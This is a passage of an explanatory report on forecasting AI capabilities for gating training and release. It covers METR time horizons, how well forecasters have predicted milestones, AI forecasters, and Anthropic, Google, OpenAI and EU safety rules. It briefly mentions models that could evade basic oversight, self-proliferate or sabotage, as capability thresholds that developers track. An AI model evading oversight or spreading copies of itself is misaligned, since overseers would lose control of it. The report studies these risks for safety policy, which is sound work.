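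Similar slopes on other benchmarks confirm METR's trend less strongly than they appear to. A critic in Transformer, a publication about AI, objects that most other benchmarks with measured horizons share METR's weaknesses. Many of their human times are also guesses, their tasks are similarly artificial, and developers train their models heavily for all of them.

The UK AI Security Institute's time horizons for hacking, and the rate at which they grow, depend heavily on the token budget, whereas METR's horizons for software engineering barely changed with a larger budget. A forecaster who applied METR's growth rate to hacking could therefore underestimate both the length of the hacking tasks agents can complete and how fast that length is growing.

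Real work is also messier than benchmark tasks. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. METR's contractors know as little about each project as the agents do, so a two-hour task takes a newcomer two hours, and an employee who knew the code might need far less time.

METR's November update tried to measure how well models do work that is hard to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving here too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and those of a year earlier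 clearly below it. Two ratings are too few to fit a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

### Exponential or faster

A constant doubling time means exponential growth. In 2025 METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves (a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date) and found that the exponential fitted much better. Doubling times have been shorter since 2023, so it is again unclear whether growth is exponential. The shorter times could mean that the growth rate keeps rising, or that it rose once, for example because developers rapidly expanded reinforcement learning from a small base, and will fall when they can't expand it as quickly.

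The main theoretical argument for acceleration is that an AI able to do anything people can do would complete tasks of any length. Its horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. METR calls this a good argument but warns that there is little data on how quickly growth would accelerate. In the AI Futures Project's model, changing only the assumption about how quickly growth accelerates moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

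Such acceleration could come from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. METR studied Anthropic's progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The time horizons don't show the same acceleration. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is no shorter than the 89 days METR measured in January for models since 2024, though the tasks and periods differ.

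Nguyen and Fithian question METR's more basic assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model in the 2-to-30-minute range would lengthen its horizon greatly with little improvement in ability. Difficulty could also level off or rise steeply among tasks longer than 30 hours, and a straight line fitted to shorter tasks would not reveal this.

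In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) goes further and argues that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, so nobody can settle whether ability itself is growing exponentially. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's measure understates progress because it demands the same success rate at every task length. The paper prefers a measure that compares models with people, and the resulting trend reaches human level on METR's software tasks in 2026.

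Lewis is probably right that the question has no general answer, but a company with a threshold in hours only needs to know when models will reach it, and the shape of the curve has little effect on that date if the threshold is nearby. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months, but it would still take about 13 months to grow from 12 hours to 167, only two months less than if it doubled every four months. For a threshold of 2,000 hours, the difference grows to about eight months. After the first year, the accelerating horizon would be only about 30% longer than the steady one. METR's error bars are too wide to detect that difference, so a company might pass its threshold before the data could show which curve is right.

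### What a horizon can warn of

Like other averages, a horizon does not show whether a model can do a particular dangerous task. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of METR's tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A dangerous task that takes an expert two hours could belong to any of these groups. The horizon is even less informative about biological weapons, because METR's tasks include no laboratory work.

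Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns the pace of progress rather than task length. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model crosses it when overall capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation of research is a plausible cause. METR has no simple formula for converting a horizon into a research speed-up. It would need to know how long people spend instructing the agent, waiting for it and checking its work, and doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over.

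The measurements also become least reliable as models approach the capability levels a gate would use. METR needs tasks that the best models fail, and few were left by early 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded collection of tasks as "nearly saturated". Without failures on long tasks, the data hardly constrain the upper part of the curve.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how large this effect can be for a different ability, answering questions without writing out any reasoning. It first estimated the model's horizon at 150 minutes. When it added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed the model would score zero on all of them, the estimate fell to 19 minutes.

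Longer tasks would help, but they take a lot of labor to create. If four people each attempted 30 month-long tasks, they would need about 20,000 hours in total, or ten working years, and some attempts would fail. Month-long projects also usually involve other people, whereas all the tasks in METR's earlier suites are for one agent working alone. Developers can use tasks that a computer can score for reinforcement learning, so models may do better on METR's tasks than on real work of the same length. Measuring a new model takes at least one or two weeks, which shortens the warning time.

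The trend is still useful for decisions that take years to carry out. In February 2026, a company worried about AI agents completing month-long tasks with a 50% success rate could have expected them in 15 months at the faster rate of growth or 27 at the slower one. The highest level of security takes an estimated two to five years to build from scratch, so at either rate the company had good reason to start immediately. If its next model was due in six months, the company could not have used the trend to determine whether that model needed stronger safeguards, because a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could alone shift the projected date by five to eight months.

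## How well experts and superforecasters have predicted AI milestones

A forecaster who extends a trend still has to judge whether the trend will continue and what it means for a particular danger. Experts can bring other evidence to that judgement, such as a company's plans or a new training method. Researchers have now scored enough AI predictions to see how much expert judgement helps.

### Scoring a forecaster

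The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators called the most accurate 2% of participants in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, "superforecasters". The company Good Judgment certifies others through its own open tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Superforecasters earned the title mainly on geopolitical questions, so their skill may not carry over to AI.

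Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose that one of four models will cross a capability threshold. Someone who gives each model a 25% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the developer which model to worry about. Someone who gives 70% to the model that crosses and 10% to each of the others is much more helpful. Researchers usually measure the difference with the Brier score:

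Brier score = average of (p − o)²

In this formula, p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example, the uniform forecaster scores 0.19 and the discriminating one 0.03. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. *ForecastBench* (2024) explains that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe.

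### Forecasts of benchmark results

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 for 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, biology, climate and nuclear war. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

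The four results were closely related, so it is fairer to say the superforecasters made one large mistake about how fast language models would improve than four separate ones. If the results had been independent and the superforecasters' probabilities had been right, all four would have happened together about once in 30,000 tries.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation either. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favour such rules. Still, a company that already has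 a good trend line should not expect a panel of experts to improve on it much.

The same institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes 339 experts and 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers had answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median date was about 2054. OpenAI's AI agents found a solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, and OpenAI published the computer-checked solution in September 2026.

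*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores 18 months of predictions by group. Benjamin Todd, a writer who sits on the LEAP panel, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months typically took six to 18 months.

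Todd's own forecasts were more aggressive than most, but they were still too low. In 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it passed that score before 2026 began. He blames two errors. He hedged between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also thought in percentage points, although on an S-shaped curve a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

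A less typical group did better. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, most of them recruited through social media and its newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the group's median forecasts were close on most benchmarks and too high on one. The table combines these results with those Todd collected.

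| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
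| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters in Todd's comparison | METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was accurate largely because of timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that had already been exceeded by the end of 2024. People who answered after it gave much higher forecasts. The new model improved accuracy more than any difference in skill did, which suggests that a forecast made before a major change in training methods may be of very little use afterwards.

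Among the AI Digest's five benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate on hacking, the subject most relevant to decisions about gating training and release. Some respondents expected companies to withhold high scores to avoid scrutiny, so they were partly forecasting what companies would disclose. A regulator who relied on such forecasts would also have trouble separating expected capability from expected disclosure.

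### Forecasts of danger

A forecast of a benchmark score can be checked within months. Real harm is much rarer, so forecasters have mostly predicted proxies for it, such as a company's risk rating or the result of a laboratory trial.

The AI Digest's respondents also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. They gave a 60% chance that it would raise its rating for hacking from low to medium, and 65% for its rating of a model's ability to act autonomously. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they gave a 30% chance of a rise from medium to high, the level at which a model meaningfully helps someone with basic training to create such a threat. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' skill.

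Biologists also underestimated AI progress in their own field. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most expected this only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8% on the troubleshooting test, about twice the average score of individual virologists on questions in their own specialities.

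A company that scheduled its safeguards around the date the experts predicted would have been at least five years late. It could have avoided the delay by running the test on existing models. Although the experts knew virology well, they apparently did not know how close AI already was to the milestone.

Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would first score highly on its tests of persuasion, hacking, self-reasoning and self-proliferation, which means acquiring resources and spreading copies without human help. Phuong and colleagues published the predictions in a 2024 paper, with median dates ranging from 2025 to 2029. The earliest dates have passed, but no one appears to have publicly scored the forecasts. Forecasts tied to a named test are a good model for gating training and release, because the developer can run the test to check them. But the developer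 also needs the probability that its next model will pass, which a median date does not provide.

Forecasters made the opposite error on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, expecting AI to help novices far more than it did. About 5% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks. Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters came closest, with a median forecast of 16%, and virologists did worst, with 40%. The groups were small, so this is only modest evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject. After seeing the result, the forecasters predicted a success rate of 7% if someone repeated the trial with newer models in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

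So within one field, forecasters expected success on a written test years later than it came, but greatly overestimated how much AI would help with practical work. The difference is easy to explain in hindsight. Developers train models on text and can quickly measure progress on a test, whereas laboratory work depends on skills that the models could describe only imperfectly and the novices had to carry out. The 2022 tournament had a similar split, with participants overestimating progress in physical technologies. They expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

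There are hardly any outcomes against which to check forecasts of harm itself. The median expert in the study by Williams and colleagues put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, falling to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers.

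A developer deciding on a delay needs conditional forecasts like these, because they estimate how much harm the safeguards would prevent. But only one version of the future will happen, so nobody can observe the risk both with and without safeguards. Even the simpler forecast is almost impossible to check, because a year without an epidemic is almost as likely if the annual risk is 1.5% (a 98.5% chance) as if it is 0.3% (a 99.7% chance).

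Later evidence gives some reason to doubt the conditional forecasts. AI met the virology condition in April 2025, which should have raised the estimated risk to about 1.5%. Later that year, Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group about a similar kind of outbreak, and the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. Differences between the groups may explain this, or people may find the conditions they named in advance less alarming once they are met.

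Some forecasting questions can only be settled by having a panel of experts judge the outcome later. Forecasters are then predicting what the panel will think, and their answers are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because of confusion over such a question.

### Shifting forecasts to correct the bias

If forecasters usually underestimate AI, a regulator could adjust every forecast towards faster progress. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, similarly publishes expert forecasts adjusted for the experts' known pessimism, as in its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). It has run 29 survey waves, so it has had many chances to measure that pessimism.

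A simple way to correct forecasts that are too low is to multiply the odds of every event by the same amount. Tripling the odds turns a forecast of 30% into 56% and one of 1% into 2.9%. It would have raised the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the mathematics gold medal to only 6.6%. Raising that forecast to 50% would have required multiplying the odds by about 42. The same correction would turn every 1% forecast into 30%, so a regulator who applied it would stop nearly all training and releases.

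The correction also has to apply to the right questions. Moving all forecasts towards faster progress would have improved those about mathematics but made the laboratory forecast even worse. A regulator could correct forecasts about benchmarks and practical harm separately, but so few forecasts of practical harm have known outcomes that there is almost no basis for correcting them.

Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. Todd says he fixed both of his errors by the end of 2025 and was more accurate afterwards, so anyone who adjusted his later forecasts for his earlier bias would have overshot. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, is a clearer example. In January 2026 she forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6's result in February, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence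 (2026), that she expected more than 100 hours. METR's measurement in November was about a working week, close to the top of her original range and well below her revised forecast. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and the year was not over, so this doesn't show that she was wrong to update.

Cotra scored ten more predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). In each of five fields, she had named a task she gave AI an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, playing Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem in that year's Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a passable visual novel, a simple story game. The only harder task it may have done was producing a publishable mathematics paper. AI agents had found the proofs, but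 people disputed whether they could write them up well enough.

A calibrated forecaster would expect about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so her record in August was consistent with good calibration. She still judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. At that pace, a milestone she expected in two years would arrive in 16 to 18 months, which is a useful correction for a company planning its security work.

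Cotra did not automatically raise her estimates for more extreme milestones, such as the full automation of AI research, to which she had given a 10% chance in 2026. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. Her caution is sensible and applies even more to dangerous abilities, which are usually harder to specify than a game or an exam.

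Correcting forecasts for past errors also assumes that the cause of those errors will persist. Much of the recent underestimation came from an acceleration in 2024 that forecasters were slow to accept. If progress slowed, a regulator still correcting for that acceleration would raise false alarms until enough new forecasts could be checked against outcomes to reveal the slowdown.

### AI systems as forecasters

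AI systems can answer thousands of questions cheaply, so they could build longer track records than any human panel. This helps explain why Abaluck wants regulators to use them. Their accuracy on ordinary questions has risen quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the main comparison, ForecastBench, using questions about events that have not happened yet. About half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest come from prediction markets and similar platforms.

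In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of large language models. The best model they tested, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. In early 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to beat the superforecaster benchmark by 2028, the experts by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). AI improved faster than the superforecasters expected, and by July 2026 several systems had roughly caught up with them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

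In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024, and mostly worked alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. The institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions, and it accepts that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. AI systems may also copy the market. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

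Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, provides independent support for the copying objection, having checked 527 ForecastBench entrants in August 2026 and found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the market price they had received. A forecaster that can only match a market is of little use for gating training or release, because there is no actively traded market for what a company's unreleased model will be able to do.

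The objection about old human forecasts is easier to answer, because Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has professional forecasters and AI systems predict the same events at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual AI system. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap between the teams had been about 20 points.

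These live results are more convincing than earlier claims of parity based on questions whose answers were already known. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for example, reports that a system matched superforecasters on questions from 2024. In such tests, a system may find traces of the outcome in its training data or search results, a problem *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses.

The best AI systems have reached about the level of top human forecasters on short-term questions about public events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that researchers still need to learn how well this success carries over to less conventional questions, including conditional ones. A gate depends on conditional questions, such as what would happen if a developer released a model without a particular safeguard. An AI system with access to a company's private training results might answer them better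 than an outside expert could, but nobody has published a test of this.

### Forecasts of 1% or less

A developer that delays a model whenever the probability of a danger exceeds 1% needs forecasters who can distinguish 0.5% from 2%. Brier scores hardly reward this skill. If an event's true probability is 2%, a forecaster who says 0.5% will score on average only about 0.0002 worse than one who says 2%. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports scores from the original ForecastBench study of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the public, a gap more than 100 times as large. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent overall score and still be wrong by a factor of four about every rare danger.

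A longer record would eventually expose the error. For independent events that each have a 2% chance, it would take about 1,400 questions for the expected difference in Brier scores to reach twice its standard error. The 2022 tournament had 38 resolved questions across all subjects.

Prediction platforms have enough questions on other subjects to compare forecasts with outcomes. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of about a million questions, collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened. But the analysis also found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, where gating decisions would most depend on the forecasts.

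No group has yet shown that its low probabilities about AI are accurate enough to gate training and release. In the clearest test so far, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal in mathematics, and it won one. A single surprise doesn't refute a 2.3% forecast, but forecasts on related questions also missed by wide margins. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, and AI solved one in September 2026.

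A developer also can't simply pick the forecasters with the best short-term records and adopt their estimates of catastrophic risk. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Among the forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed before the laboratory results came out, a quarter put the probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. A developer whose threshold for delay was 0.1% would go ahead if it used the first group's estimates and delay if it used the second's.

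## Periodic testing or advance forecasts: what current rules rely on

The main rules in force rely on tests of existing models and on a short-term forecast, usually unstated, that each result will hold until the next test. They differ mainly in what triggers action and whether that action can stop a model.

### Anthropic's testing intervals before 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Under the original rule, quoted in *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy*, Anthropic would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective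 compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so a method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles the effective compute.

Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. A model that only just passed a test could be scaled up fourfold before the next one, which left a factor of 1.5 for the response. If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic later used as an example, growth by that remaining factor would take about two months. That is barely enough time to improve misuse classifiers, and far too little for any slower response.

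In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that testing every three months had left teams too little time to improve their methods, and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect the results.

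Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold step and the six-month limit, whichever came first. The second limit was set in calendar time because Anthropic had no good measure of how much fine-tuning and similar methods added. After a full round of tests, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". If it could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Uncertainty therefore led to stronger safeguards, which is the right default when failing to notice a crossed threshold is much worse than a delay.

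Six months is a long time at recent rates of progress. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six. *Anthropic announcing our updated responsible scaling policy* accepted the six-month interval for now, but warned that it would be uncomfortable once models were closer to dangerous and progress was faster.

### The 2026 redesign

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, changed the consequences of reaching a capability threshold. Anthropic had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. The new version drops that promise. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its competitors do. Stronger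 measures, such as security at roughly RAND's level SL4, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund report a second reason, that the old policy discouraged honesty because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

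Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and led the rewrite, gave a further reason. He wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Those thresholds required protection against state hackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without a pause, possibly of years, or restrictions with a similar effect. So Anthropic had a forecast with about two years' notice, and it responded by changing the rule. A more accurate forecast would not have helped, because the company was unwilling to accept the pause or restrictions needed to put that protection in place.

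Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used internally, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research. These deadlines apply only to publication, so a model can remain in use while Anthropic writes about it.

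Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Both promises require forecasting what other companies will build, which is harder than forecasting Anthropic's own models because it cannot see competitors' training runs. Under the policy, Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't commit to doing so.

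One threshold, Anthropic's for AI research, can be crossed on a forecast alone, because it covers a doubling in the pace of progress that the company either observes or expects. In Anthropic's example, effective compute that had been growing ninefold a year would have to grow about 81-fold in a year. But Anthropic redefined this threshold in February 2026, revised it in April and July, and acknowledges that it has been hard to pin down. Forecasters cannot build a record of predicting it while its definition changes this often.

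Williams and Freund disliked the redesign at first but came to view it more favourably. They worry that it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. On balance, they prefer openness about constraints to a promise the company would not have kept. They note that the old promise had an escape clause for when competitors lacked similar safeguards. The Risk Reports provide more evidence than before, particularly about internal models. But the new policy is a weaker gate, because Anthropic can proceed even if it concludes in a report that the risk is high.

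### Google's alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets Critical Capability Levels, which are capability thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm. Each level has an alert threshold, designed to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Periodic testing involves a short-term forecast of how far a model could advance between tests, and the alert threshold makes that forecast explicit.

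Google sets no fixed interval for testing. It fully assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. After later post-training runs, it checks whether the model has improved enough to need another full assessment. It may test more often, or move the alert thresholds, if progress is so fast that the safety buffer is no longer adequate. The framework gives no figure for the buffer, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is adequate.

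After an alert, Google estimates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the first threshold was too cautious, but it also gives a company under commercial pressure an easy way to stop the alerts. A published rule for changing thresholds would reduce that temptation.

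In April 2026 Google added two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers a model that understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. These levels are lower than the critical ones, but Google defines them by the size of the harm, so reaching one doesn't show how soon a model will reach the next.

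Google's first critical level for AI research applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially sped up as a result. Anthropic, by contrast, can act on an expected acceleration before it begins. For all its levels, Google may wait until a model reaches the level to decide on specific safeguards. This could work for classifiers, which take months to put in place, but not for security measures that take years.

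### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, sets measurable capability thresholds in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and must also have them while it develops a Critical model.

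OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI applied the stricter controls to its Astra model, here too because it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

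A trigger based on test results is a poor fit for a duty that applies during development. Safeguards should be in place from the moment a model becomes Critical, but the developer finds out only by testing a checkpoint that already has the capability. To have the safeguards ready in time, the developer would need a forecast or would have to apply them to every large run. Preparation was also a problem for OpenAI because its 2025 framework did not specify how to respond to a Critical model, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023.

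OpenAI has since proposed limits that all developers would share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that developers would have to show at each successive threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text and follows directly from its loss:

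perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.0 nats gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 1.8 gives about 6.0. Since developers can predict loss from small models to within about 1%, they could forecast when a model will cross a perplexity threshold far better than when it will gain a dangerous ability. But the backtests found that different model families acquired the same ability at quite different losses, and pretraining loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. A perplexity threshold would therefore be a poor measure of danger, though it would work well as a common trigger for further tests.

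### The EU code and its duty to forecast

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. They may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable.

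The code also requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points the developer chooses, which can be based on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must normally update its report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months.

Unlike the company frameworks, the code contains a general duty to forecast. A developer must estimate when it reasonably expects to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and forecasts made jointly with other companies. The developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

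These estimates do not automatically trigger any action. A developer that expects to pass a tier next month may continue just as it would if it expected to pass it in three years. The estimates are useful because they give the AI Office dated predictions about defined tiers, which it could later score. Within a few years, this could produce a record, largely missing today, of how well developers forecast their own models' dangerous abilities.

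| Rule | What triggers action | Timing | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests that put a model within the safety buffer | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | Stronger safeguards, or a pause |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Failure to show that a threshold is far enough away | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, or 6 months of other improvements | Stronger safeguards, or a pause |
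| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The reporting schedule, or a much riskier model | Every 3 to 6 months, and within 30 days of finding much greater internal risk | A published analysis, with delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Google, version 3.1 | An alert threshold | Before first external release, and after later post-training runs if the model has improved enough | A response plan |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | High or Critical capability | Before release, and for Critical also during development | Safeguards must be adequate |
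| EU code | Risks the developer cannot show to be acceptable | Trigger points the developer chooses, with reports at least every 6 months | The developer may not proceed |

### The case for frequent testing

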